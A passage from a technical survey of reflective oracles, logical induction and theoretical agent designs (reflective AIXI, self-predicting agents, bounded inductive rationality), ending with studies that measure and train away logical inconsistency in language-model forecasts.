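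This would be a poor guarantee for an AI whose mistakes could be permanent, because it compares the player with the best that anyone could do from its current position. A player that causes an irreversible disaster while exploring counts as optimal afterwards, since nothing it could do would help. The caution that keeps the Bayesian player from learning also prevents some disasters.

### Why no program can compute one

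Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that a reflective oracle answers 1 to any given query. Then someone could write a program T that does this calculation for the query (T, 1/2), without consulting the oracle, and prints 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

T tosses no coins, so it always prints the same thing. If T prints 1, the oracle must always answer 1, so the calculated result is at least 2/3 and T prints 0. If T prints 0, the oracle must always answer 0, so the result is at most 1/3 and T prints 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no program can do the calculation.

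The self-contradicting program M did not cause this problem because it received only a random answer. T would learn the probabilities behind the answer, so randomising the answer would not prevent the problem. Leike and colleagues use this argument to show that no program can solve the halting problem with reflective oracles in general, and note that a similar argument rules out computing a reflective oracle.

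The contradiction remains even if the oracle only has to be right when M's probability is far from p, because T prints 1 with probability 0 or 1, which is as far from 1/2 as possible. The full reflective oracle therefore fails the computability test. It also fails the cost test, because no program can compute it and so it has no running time.

### Approximation without a stopping rule

Some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable. Leike and colleagues give a search that takes all queries in a fixed order and builds a table of answers. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries, and every answer is a multiple of 2^(−k). The search tests a table by running the programs in those queries for k steps, using the table to answer their oracle calls, and checking whether the results contradict any answer. To reach the next stage, it adds a query, halves the spacing between possible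 answers, and may change each earlier answer by at most 2^(−k−1). If it finds no consistent extension, it backtracks to an earlier stage and tries a different table.

The search can always continue, because rounding off a true reflective oracle gives a consistent table at every stage. Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the search backtracks to it only a finite number of times. Every answer eventually settles, and the limit is a reflective oracle. But the number of tables grows quickly. At stage 10, the programs run for only ten steps, but each of the ten answers has 1,025 possible values, which gives about 1.3 × 10³⁰ tables.

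Wyeth and colleagues state in their abstract that programs can approximate their solution arbitrarily closely. This is true only in the weak sense that applies to any limit-computable quantity. If the search never abandons the table it has at stage k, every answer in that table is within 2^(−k) of its final value. But nobody can tell whether the search will abandon a table, because even one that has lasted for a million more stages may still lead to a dead end.

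No stopping rule can work for every query, because a program with such a rule could run the search until its answers were within 1/3, which the argument about T rules out. Limit-computability is weak evidence that reflective oracles could lead to practical methods, because the halting problem is limit-computable too, though Leike and colleagues take it as a sign that their result could do so. The search fails the approximation test because it provides no stated guarantee at the point where the computation stops.

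Many reflective oracles do not meet even this standard. An oracle's answers about programs that never stop can be arbitrary, so they could contain information that no search would recover. Designers who wanted their agents to share an oracle could agree on one version of the search, with the same order of queries and the same choices at each step, but two agents that stopped it at different stages might still get different answers.

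### Oracles for a limited set of questions

Restricting the queries removes the computability problem. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of n queries in which each program consults the oracle at most B times, and only about queries in the set. They turn the set into an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, and any equilibrium gives a consistent oracle for the set.

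In this game, each of the n main players represents a query, and the probability that the player takes action 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. A program that asks the same question several times needs independent answers, so each main player has B copies. Each copy plays a variant of Matching Pennies against its own opponent, which forces the copy to take action 1 with the same probability as the main player. Ten queries with up to five consultations each give a game with 110 players. Any method for finding Nash equilibria will then find the oracle, but no known method is efficient in every case.

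The program T cannot break this construction because it cannot be in the set, which may contain only programs that are certain to stop. Writing down the game requires tracing what each program in the set does, so T would have to trace itself and would never finish.

An agent can also act on slightly inaccurate answers. Suppose the oracle is reliable except when the test program's probability is within 0.01 of 1/2. The agent can then choose the worse action only if the two payoffs differ by at most 0.02, so agents sharing this oracle would be within 0.02 of an equilibrium. For a finite set of queries, a designer could get such a guarantee by calculating the equilibrium accurately enough. This limited oracle therefore passes the computability and approximation tests, and it could be used in a one-off game between known programs. A learner that considers every possible program asks about infinitely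 many, so a finite set of queries would not be enough for it.

The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* restricts the programs' running time instead, with one time limit for the whole chain of programs and queries. Only finitely many queries fit within the limit, so a program can calculate the oracle. Limiting each program to polynomial time would not be enough. A program given the number n could simulate n steps of a long computation and, if the computation had not finished, ask the oracle what the same program does when given 2ⁿ. Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n digits, but it gives the next program exponentially more time, so the oracle would have to answer questions about computations of any length. The post describes these results as "super-preliminary", and a commenter noted that its existence proof did not seem rigorous, though they expected it to work.

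Bounded oracles of this kind are computable, but computing them would probably be extremely slow, because they can solve the satisfiability problem that slows down Budgeter. The post *bounded oracle induction* shows how. Given a logical formula with 100 variables, a short program can set each variable to true or false at random and print 1 if the formula is true. If any setting works, the program prints 1 with probability at least 2^(−100), and otherwise it never does. One query with p = 2^(−101) tells the two cases apart. A fast bounded oracle would therefore solve satisfiability efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

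The same post uses a bounded oracle to rebuild logical induction. Its market finds its prices by querying the oracle about the market's own output. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which underlies logical induction, is a special case of Kakutani's, which underlies reflective oracles. The post does not prove a conjecture it needs to show that the new market inherits all the properties of a logical inductor. The oracle replaces MarketMaker's search for a fixed point, but the oracle's answers would still have to be computed.

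## Agent designs on paper that use the two results

Researchers have specified complete agents that rely on a reflective oracle or something similar, but none of these agents is computable. Logical induction is computable, but the obvious way to build an agent around it fails because probabilities alone don't determine what to do. The closest anyone has come to a computable design is a theory of repeated decisions that uses logical induction's market but not its probabilities.

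### Reflective AIXI

Solomonoff induction needs a prediction from every program it considers, including programs that run forever without printing anything. A halting oracle would identify those programs, but the predictor would still be more powerful than any world it considers.

Fallenstein and colleagues' 2015 work on AIXI gives the predictor and its hypotheses the same reflective oracle. For each program M, which may run forever, they construct a program N that halts with probability 1. N queries the oracle on whether M prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then tosses a fair coin. On heads, N prints the oracle's answer. On tails, it checks 3/4 if the answer was yes or 1/4 if it was no, and tosses again, halving the range each time.

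Suppose M prints 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle answers yes for 0.5, no for 0.75, yes for 0.625 and yes for 0.6875. N therefore prints 1 if the coin first lands heads on the first, third or fourth toss. These outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to 0.6875, and later tosses bring the total to 0.7.

To make a prediction, the reflective version of Solomonoff induction picks one of these programs at random, with short programs more likely. It keeps the program with a probability equal to the chance that the program would have produced the data so far, and otherwise starts again. When it keeps a program, it prints that program's next bit. Suppose there are only two programs, equally likely, one that always prints 1 and one that tosses a fair coin, and the data so far are 111. The predictor always keeps the first program when it picks it and keeps the second one time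 in eight, so it prints another 1 with probability 17/18, the same probability that Bayes' theorem gives.

For 100 bits of coin tosses, this would take about 10³⁰ attempts. But any program with the oracle can skip them by querying the oracle about the predictor, which leaves nearly all the computation to the oracle.

The new predictor can consider worlds that contain the predictor itself. For example, a world might output the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, as somebody could do to a real predictor. The only consistent probability is then 1/2. In their conference presentation, Fallenstein and colleagues state a theorem that the predictor's probabilities converge to the correct ones in any world that a program with the oracle could generate, including this one.

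Reflective AIXI extends the same construction to actions and rewards. Its hypotheses can include other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that its environment contains them, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium.

Reflective AIXI fixes the mismatch in computing power between AIXI and the environments it models, but it keeps the barrier between the agent and its world. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI*, only sensory data and actions can cross that barrier. Reflective AIXI can model a perfect copy of itself inside its environment, but it still treats its own decision-making as something outside that environment.

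Fallenstein and colleagues also conceded that the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles. They expected real systems to be uncertain about mathematical facts when predicting one another, the kind of uncertainty that logical induction describes.

### Agents that predict their own actions

MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* describes the agents in the 2015 game-theory paper as using *causal decision theory*. Under this theory, an agent chooses actions by their effects, so it defects in a prisoner's dilemma even against an exact copy of itself.

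*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for an agent that would cooperate. The team, mostly from Google, includes Hutter, who invented AIXI. The agent considers hypotheses about whole *universes*, each of which describes how the agent and everything around it behave. It uses one model to predict both its own actions and its observations, and it updates its beliefs on both. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about the environment only on its observations.

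Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent assigns 40% probability to a universe in which both players cooperate, 40% to one in which both defect, and 20% to one in which each tosses a fair coin.

If the agent assumes that it cooperates, it rules out the universe where both players defect. The probability that the other player also cooperates is then 0.45/0.5, or 90%, and the agent expects 2.7. If it assumes that it defects, the probability that the other player cooperates is 10%, and the agent expects 1.4, so it cooperates. An ordinary agent would put the probability that the other player cooperates at 50% whatever it did. It would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

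This way of choosing is called *evidential decision theory*. The agent picks the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that is rational, since an action can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it makes sense for agents that resemble one another, for example because they were built from the same base model.

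Meulemans and colleagues also show that simplicity favours universes whose agents resemble each other. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, while a universe with two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. Solomonoff's weights halve with every extra bit, so the universe with two copies gets nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight. They prove that, with these weights, an agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment.

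#### How the agents' predictions become consistent

The agents face the grain-of-truth problem because each one's behaviour depends on its predictions of the others. Meulemans and colleagues solve it with a *reflective universal inductor*, a prediction model that covers universes containing agents that use the same model. They prove that such an inductor exists and offer it as an alternative to a reflective oracle.

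If the model gives the actual universe a positive weight, its predictions converge to the correct ones, even while the other agents keep learning. Many standard reinforcement learning methods, by contrast, assume that the agent's environment stays the same.

Classical game theory doesn't describe where such agents end up, so Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including those about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the beliefs about these relations are also accurate. The agents get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they need additional conditions to reach an embedded equilibrium.

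The difference comes from actions that nobody takes. The convergence theorem covers only what happens after the actions an agent chooses. If two agents settle into cooperating, neither sees what would follow if it defected. The design requires every possible history to keep a nonzero probability, so the agent always has some belief about defecting, but that belief need not be correct.

#### Predicting instead of planning

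Self-prediction can also replace some of AIXI's search through future moves. The agent predicts its later behaviour and, assuming that prediction holds, plans only its next action or next few actions. Each choice slightly improves on the predicted behaviour, and as the predictions catch up, the agent improves further. Under further assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent looking a fixed number of steps ahead eventually does as well as one that plans without limit.

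A 2023 design called Self-AIXI already worked this way, but it kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Wyeth and colleagues answered a question this design had left open by using reflective oracles to construct a self-predictive agent whose beliefs about its own behaviour are consistent with what it does. Like their other results, this construction is only limit-computable.

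The reflective universal inductor covers every computable universe, so it cannot be computable, for much the same reason that a reflective oracle cannot be. If a program could calculate its predictions, some computable universe would always output the bit to which the inductor assigned lower probability.

The inductor is therefore limit-computable at best. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical connection to today's AI systems, which also predict actions and observations with one model. Their theory may help explain how these systems will treat one another. That would be useful, but it is a different aim from building an agent out of understood parts. The universes that survive the agent's updating would also be as opaque as the programs that survive in Solomonoff induction.

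### Why a logical inductor does not yet make decisions

"Logical Induction" (2016) lists desiderata for a good reasoner and notes that its algorithm lacks some of them. Desideratum 15 is the ability to direct effort at a particular question that matters for a decision. For example, someone who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) would look for statements that might imply or refute it. The logical induction algorithm has no mechanism for this. When it runs for another day, it considers whatever its traders trade, which may or may not improve the price of the statement in question.

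The paper suggests that a separate program could decide what to think about and consult a partly trained logical inductor about which mathematical facts are likely to be related. The program might sometimes decide that its time was best spent training the inductor further. The paper calls these ideas purely speculative.

Desideratum 16 is to give sensible answers about situations that cannot happen. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve of an unexpected kind. Andrew Wiles then proved the theorem, so assuming it is false now leads to a contradiction, and in formal logic anything follows from a contradiction, including 1 = 2. The earlier answer still seems better. A logical inductor may have reasonable beliefs about such cases before a proof is found, but no theorem guarantees this.

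This matters for decisions because a deterministic agent takes only one of the actions it considers, so the statement that its program outputs any of the others is mathematically false.

#### The $5 note and the $10 note

Suppose an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note every day. Each day it uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate how much money it will have *given that* it takes the $5 note, and how much *given that* it takes the $10 note. It takes the $5 note if the first estimate is higher, and otherwise the $10 note. With some logical inductors, this agent takes the $5 note forever instead of learning to take the $10 note.

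The estimates come from conditional bets, which are refunded if the condition turns out to be false. A trader that starts with most of the money in the market could offer, every day and for almost nothing, a contract that pays the value of the $10 note if the agent takes it. This would keep the contract's price close to zero, so the agent would estimate that taking the $10 note is worth almost nothing and take the $5 note instead.

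The condition is then false, so the trader returns the money and loses nothing. It can make the same offer the next day. Traders that buy the contract gain nothing, because it never pays out. No trader makes unlimited money, so the market still meets the logical induction criterion. The agent's mistaken belief persists because the agent acts on it, which keeps the condition false.

Agents that reason by formal proof can make the same mistake. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if an agent proves that it will take the $5 note, it can also prove that if it takes the $10 note, it will get nothing.

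A designer could easily repair this example by requiring the inductor's conditional estimates to agree with everything it has already proved, since it can prove that a $10 note is worth $10. The repair doesn't help when the agent cannot prove the results of its actions in the time available, which is the situation designers turned to logical induction to handle.

#### Trying every action occasionally

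Another repair is to make the agent take any action to which its inductor gives a very low probability, say below 1%. The $10 contract then sometimes pays out, the trader that underpriced it loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 note about 99% of the time. But an agent that makes many decisions would also have to try disastrous actions.

Exploring also differs from choosing because others may be able to predict one and not the other. Suppose the agent receives the note it takes plus $100 times the probability its own inductor gave to its taking the $5 note. If it nearly always took the $5 note, it would collect about $104 a day. But whenever it explores, that probability is already fixed, so taking the $10 note brings $5 more than taking the $5 note. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 note and collects about $11 a day.

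Some difficulties remain even with an accurate and very powerful predictor. In poker, a player's winnings with a strong hand depend on how opponents expect the player to act with a weak one. A player who thinks only about the present hand has no reason to bluff, but one who chose a strategy before seeing the cards would sometimes want to. One proposed solution is for an agent to choose its whole strategy using the beliefs it had before it learned anything. A logical inductor's early prices may be nonsense, which would leave it without a sensible starting point. An agent in this position would prefer to replace its own way of deciding, which is a bad property in a design meant to stay as its makers built it.

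### Learning which advice to follow

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Garrabrant with pointing out why an agent cannot simply choose the best action according to a logical inductor. They think random exploration could solve the problem, but do not want rationality to require it. Their theory instead removes the question of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

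The agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, states an estimate of its reward and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines no rewards for options the agent did not take. The agent also has a list of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward.

A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
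- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by doing what it recommends. Its record on those tests, which is the total of rewards minus promises, must fall without limit.

In the example with the notes, suppose the $5 note gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 note a reward of 1. One hypothesis is "take the $10 note and expect 1". Every test of this hypothesis gives exactly 1, so its record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be 1 from some day on. Since its estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, the agent must take the $10 note almost every time. The wealthy trader's trick fails because a hypothesis that warns against the $10 note cannot prevent the test.

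#### An auction instead of a market

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by giving an algorithm. Each hypothesis bids for control of the decision, up to the reward it promises or the wealth it has, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, makes the choice and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. All hypotheses also get a small regular allowance, so that even a poor one can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

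One suggested allowance gives the hypothesis in place i on the list 1/(n × i²) on day n. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the $5 note and bids 0.5 every day, and the second recommends the $10 note. After four days, the second has received about 0.52, which is enough to outbid the first and collect a reward of 1. From then on it can bid 1 every day and win.

A good hypothesis further down the list has to wait much longer. In place 20, it needs more than 10⁸⁶ days to save 0.5 with this allowance. Replacing n with its square root in the formula would cut the wait to about 10,000 days. But the allowances also let hypotheses bid more than they can deliver, and the agent's estimates over those 10,000 days could then be too high by about 0.03 on average.

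The algorithm runs far faster than logical induction. If the hypotheses run within a given time limit, the agent exceeds that limit only by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, no such agent can run within the same limit as its hypotheses.

#### What the theory promises, and when

The guarantees cover several kinds of decision that cause trouble for other theories. In one, option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A perfect reasoner that knew its own choice would prefer the other option. Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agent learns to take A almost every time. In another, an option pays according to distant binary digits of pi. If no efficient method can predict those digits, the agent learns to treat the option as worth at least 0.5.

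When two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, they can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round. But the theory also allows roughly any other pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself, so it gives no reason to expect cooperation.

Each agent learns to maximise its current reward and ignores the effect of its choices on later decisions, so the theory does not cover planning. All the guarantees hold only in the long run.

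The testing requirement is as dangerous as exploration by Thompson sampling. If a hypothesis recommends a catastrophic action and promises a reward of 1, its promise may keep exceeding the agent's own estimate, and the agent then has to try the action repeatedly. The agent's hypotheses can be any efficient programs, so a designer who wanted to know why it made a choice would have to understand the program that won the auction.

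Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their agent could also have the consistent beliefs of a logical inductor, and whether the theory could help build better real-world systems. They conjecture that a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build one of their agents.

### Joining the two results

Bounded oracle induction is an algorithm that uses a time-limited reflective oracle to rebuild logical induction. Each day the market picks a program and a budget at random. The program names a claim, such as "φ or ψ is true", and the market draws a possible world from its own probability distribution, restricted to worlds where the claim holds. This makes the distribution depend on itself, and the oracle's answers keep it consistent.

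A trader in this market spreads one dollar over possible worlds. When the true world becomes known, the trader receives the amount it put on that world divided by the market's probability for that world. Suppose the market gives φ a probability of 25%, and a trader spreads its dollar over the worlds where φ is true, in proportion to the market's probabilities. It gets $4 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, as if it had bought four ordinary shares in φ at 25 cents each.

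Under this payment rule, a designer could not read a trader's bets as its opinion. Suppose the market gives φ a probability of 50%, while a trader's evidence supports 60%. Splitting the dollar 60–40 between φ and its negation has an expected profit of 4 cents, but putting all of it on φ has one of 20 cents. The most profitable trader therefore bets as if it were more confident than its evidence justifies, though the market's probability still moves in the right direction.

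Given the oracle, the construction provably prevents any trader within a chosen time limit from making unlimited money at bounded risk. The claim that the market keeps all the good properties of a logical inductor depends on the conjecture mentioned earlier. The algorithm only makes predictions. Its author thought it might lead to a version of AIXI, which would still need a way to judge untaken actions.

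Abram Demski's *market logic* starts from a different weakness of logical induction, which settles traders' bets on statements containing "and", "or" and "not" by the rules of classical logic. The fact that its prices come to obey the classical laws of probability is therefore not independent evidence for those laws. Demski mentions that Sam Eisenstat privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. There, the prices of a statement and its negation need not add up to $1.

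Demski wants to find out which logic a market would produce if nobody chose one in advance. His traders buy and sell goods of any kind, each priced between $0 and $1, through a market-maker that never takes a risk. Logical relations then correspond to exchanges that can never lose money. For example, a certificate that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow is always worth at least as much as one that pays $1 if it rains *and* the morning is cloudy. Trading the second for the first is therefore always safe, just as "rain and clouds" implies "rain". A dollar represents "true", because no good is worth more, and betting against a good represents "not".

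The traders in this market can also jump from buying to selling at a single price, as long as any mixture of the two is allowed at that price. The same device makes reflective oracles possible, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the prices exist. Goods never have to be settled, which could suit an agent that never takes most of its options. But Demski's opening sketch doesn't define a computable market or give a rule for choosing an action.

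## Programs and experiments based on logical induction

Few working programs have been based on logical induction, and most of them use its betting idea without its algorithm. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues described an experiment that would test the idea with few resources, and left it for others to run.

### An experiment left for others

Garrabrant and colleagues' Desideratum 14 is that a method for assigning probabilities to logical claims should run efficiently enough to use in practice. Logical inductors don't meet this requirement, but the team thought it plausible that practical methods inspired by logical inductors could still handle logical uncertainty well, just as practical relatives of Solomonoff induction often forecast well.

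The experiment mentioned earlier uses gradient descent to find prices for a few traders in a narrow subject. The traders would run in at most linear time.

For example, an experiment could use a thousand short programs that each print 1 or 0, with two sentences about each, "it prints 1" and "it prints 0". One trader sells shares in both sentences about a program when they cost more than $1 together, and buys both when they cost less. If both prices start at 60 cents, the trader sells, and the search lowers the prices step by step until they reach 50 cents. A second trader might buy "it prints 1" for programs that contain a certain instruction, because such programs have usually printed 1. Its purchases would raise the price of that sentence for programs with the same instruction that nobody has run yet. The experimenter could then run those programs and compare the results with the prices.

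This experiment should run easily on a laptop, but the outcome would be hard to interpret. Garrabrant and colleagues asked whether the method would work "given sufficient insight and tweaking", so a failure could always mean that the experimenter chose the wrong traders. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this version of the experiment.

### The algorithm in Python

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a small package that implements the 2016 algorithm. It accompanies a guide for software engineers that Alex Flint published on the forum LessWrong. The developer chose simplicity over efficiency, and the program finds its prices by the slow brute-force search described earlier.

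For each update, the user supplies a trading algorithm and an observation, which is a sentence the program should treat as true from then on. The user chooses the traders because working through the full list of efficient programs would be impractical in a test.

In one example, the only trader deals in "Socrates is a man". At price p it orders 8 − 10p shares, limited to between −1 and 1. It buys a whole share at 70 cents or less, sells one at 90 cents or more, and does nothing at 80 cents. The program searches through fractions and returns a price of exactly 4/5. The sentence gets a probability of 80% because the only trader values the share at 80 cents.

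The package's main example makes two updates and prints the resulting probabilities. After the first update, "the sky is blue" has probability 1.000000 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has probability 0.000000, which is a contradiction because the first sentence implies the second. Anyone who could sell a share in the first sentence for $1 and buy a share in the second for nothing would be certain to gain at least $1. The second update swaps the two probabilities, which removes the contradiction but moves "the sky is blue" from 1.000000 to 0.000000. The program also gives probability 0.000000 to a new sentence that combines "the sky is green" with "the world is round".

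None of this breaks the rules of logical induction, which allow any prices for finitely many days. The extreme prices don't reflect strong evidence either, because the program can always safely set a price of $1 when a trader is determined to buy and $0 when a trader is determined to sell. In a third example, the user's last observation is "Socrates is a man", but the program still gives that sentence a probability of 0. The only trader deals in a different sentence, "if Socrates is a man, he is mortal", so nobody corrects the price.

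These runs confirm that a programmer can turn the definitions into working code and inspect every formula in it. They don't show whether the code can learn a pattern before the proofs are found, which is the property that would make logical induction useful. Testing that would take a long sequence of related sentences and enough traders for at least one to find the pattern.

### Measuring contradictions in forecasts

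Other researchers have used bets to look for contradictions in the probabilities given by language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) does this for forecasts of real events. Nobody can score a forecast about 2028 until 2028, but contradictions among a forecaster's answers are visible immediately. Pallavi Sudhir also co-wrote the 2024 paper on a simpler market for logical sentences.

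Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. Paleka and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices from an automated market-maker. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to q receives log(q/p) dollars if the event happens, and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. A trader who moves both parties to 50% earns about 22 cents on the loser and loses about 18 cents on the winner, for a profit of about 4 cents whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the largest profit a trader can guarantee in this way.

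A set of forecasts counts as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit is at least 1 cent, which corresponds to giving one party a 50% chance of winning and the other 60%. The measure is stricter near certainty. If an event gets 89% and its opposite gets 1%, the total is also ten points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is nearly 6 cents.

The study used ten logical rules. The simplest is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Another is that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of both. The study took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model generated another 1,000 from news articles. All had known answers that postdated the models' training data. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the negations, paraphrases and combinations, and a further model call rejected those that didn't have the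 intended logical form.

Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation test on 58% of the sets built from the forecasting sites and the paraphrase test on 56%. It failed less often, 27% of the time, on the rule that a claim can't be more probable than its consequences.

More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, at least among those tested. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Over all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 for the news questions. For the conditional rule it was 0.92 and 0.71, but for negation it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that contradicted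 themselves more on negation tended to forecast slightly better.

Better models may simply be both more consistent and better at forecasting. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the overall correlations for consistency. The sample of models was also small, as the paper acknowledges.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to use the bets to improve the forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks a base model (GPT-4o mini) a question and its negation, then returns the consistent probabilities that a profit-seeking trader would move the forecasts to. They also applied the method to its own output, up to four times. With negation, each application doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four applications need 16 forecasts. Cost limited the experiments to a few rules.

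The correction made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it used, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% satisfies several of the rules perfectly.

### Training a model against a trader

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trains the model itself to avoid contradictions instead of correcting its answers. The training penalises the model for the profit that a trader could make from its contradictions. The paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026 and has not been peer-reviewed.

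Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training produces some contradictions even when it works perfectly. Suppose half the people who wrote the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it tend to write in a particular style. A perfect predictor of the text might then give the claim 60% in that style and 40% in the other. A trader who buys a share in the claim at 40 cents and sells one at 60 makes 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data wouldn't close the gap, because style is evidence about which author is writing. But rephrasing a question shouldn't change the answer, since style isn't evidence about whether the claim is true.

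Checking a model's probabilities for every possible contradiction is as hard as the satisfiability problem that slows down logical induction, so Dragonevskiy limits the traders to a few claims at a time. In the main experiments, a trader compares two prices, either for a claim and its negation or for the same claim in two question formats. Profit is measured per share traded, so if a model gives 60% to both a claim and its negation, the trader sells half a share of each for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents.

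#### A stopping rule that fired

Dragonevskiy first measured four existing models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Three were from the Qwen2.5 family and the fourth was SmolLM3. A rule written in advance called for closing the project if the median profit was below 5 cents for every model. The medians ranged from about zero to 2.4 cents, so the rule applied.

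Dragonevskiy accepted the result for that measure and then looked for larger profits elsewhere in the data. The same claim often had a different probability as a yes/no question in Russian than as a true/false question in English. Trading between the two formats made 15 cents on average against the smallest Qwen model and 6 cents against the largest. Advance rules are meant to discourage switching to a new target after the old one fails, but Dragonevskiy labeled this step as after the fact and wrote new criteria before each training experiment.

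The bets turned out to be a good way to catch measurement errors. In the first run, a Cyrillic letter used as an answer option was also the first letter of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers. A filter for bad readings missed the problem, but the prices in different formats disagreed enough to reveal it, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run.

#### Consistent but uninformative

The first training experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in four separate runs, or *seeds*, each with different random choices. In each run, a control copy learned to answer factual questions correctly. A second copy trained on the same data with an extra penalty equal to the trader's profit. The trader didn't have to learn anything, because with only two prices to compare, a simple formula gives the best bet.

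The penalty cut the profit from negations by a factor of 133. It cut the profit between formats by a factor of 2.2, above the target of 2, but the results varied so much between seeds that the experiment failed this criterion. It also failed the requirement that factual accuracy not suffer. In two of the four runs, the model did no better than chance at questions that required chaining comparisons together. Dragonevskiy reports that some failing models gave everything a probability of about 50%, while others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

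The second experiment added a Brier score penalty for probabilities far from the known answer and ran ten seeds. It saved the best version of each model during training, for both the control and the trained copies. It met all its criteria, though only eight of the ten runs were stable, the minimum required.

| Result on questions not used in training | Untrained | Control, first experiment | Trader penalty only | Control, second experiment | Trader and truth penalties |
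|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negations, cents | 23.7 | 33.1 | 0.3 | 28.2 | 0.15 |
| Mean profit between formats, cents | about 10 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Correct on facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
| Correct on chained comparisons | 72–73% | 95% | 70% | 94% | 91% |

Ordinary training on facts made the models contradict themselves more on negations than before. The trader's penalty reversed this, and some of the improvement spread to a rule outside the training, that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Dragonevskiy's theory had predicted that training on pairs of claims wouldn't help with patterns involving three. This prediction held for claims joined by "and" in the first experiment but failed for the height rule.

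#### Larger models and a trader that learns

The same settings worked less well on the 7-billion-parameter model. The profit from negations fell to zero, but the profit between formats fell only by a factor of 1.9, just short of the target. The model also failed the accuracy and stability tests, and one run in four collapsed on factual questions. Two other configurations avoided the collapse, but Dragonevskiy ran each with only two seeds.

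In another experiment, a small neural network replaced the fixed trader. It divided its stake among four real opportunities and four decoys, where the supposed logical connection was false and no bet was sure to win. It wasn't given the right answers, but the share it put on the real opportunities rose from about 50% to about 75%. The language model that trained against it became about as consistent as one trained against the formula. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a trader finding a pattern for itself, though the network had only eight candidates to choose from.

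A later experiment removed the trader and kept the truth penalty. The profit between formats stayed at about the control's level, so the earlier improvement there came from the trader. On negations, the truth penalty alone cut the profit from 28 cents to 12, so it accounts for part of the main result. Dragonevskiy also repeated the experiment on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, and the profit between formats fell by half.

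#### What the small scale leaves open

The most worrying result is that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1 before any of this training. A model that confidently answers "yes" to a claim and "no" to its negation is consistent whether or not the claim is true. Some of the larger models' apparent consistency may therefore be overconfidence, and the betting measure can't distinguish the two.

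Dragonevskiy discloses other weaknesses. The "pre-registered" criteria were dated files in the project's own directory, with no outside registry to confirm the dates. Language models acted as referees for earlier drafts. All the test questions came from a few templates, and nobody has tried the method on ordinary text. A model can also be consistent but wrong, like Dragonevskiy's example of a flat-earther whose beliefs all agree with one another.

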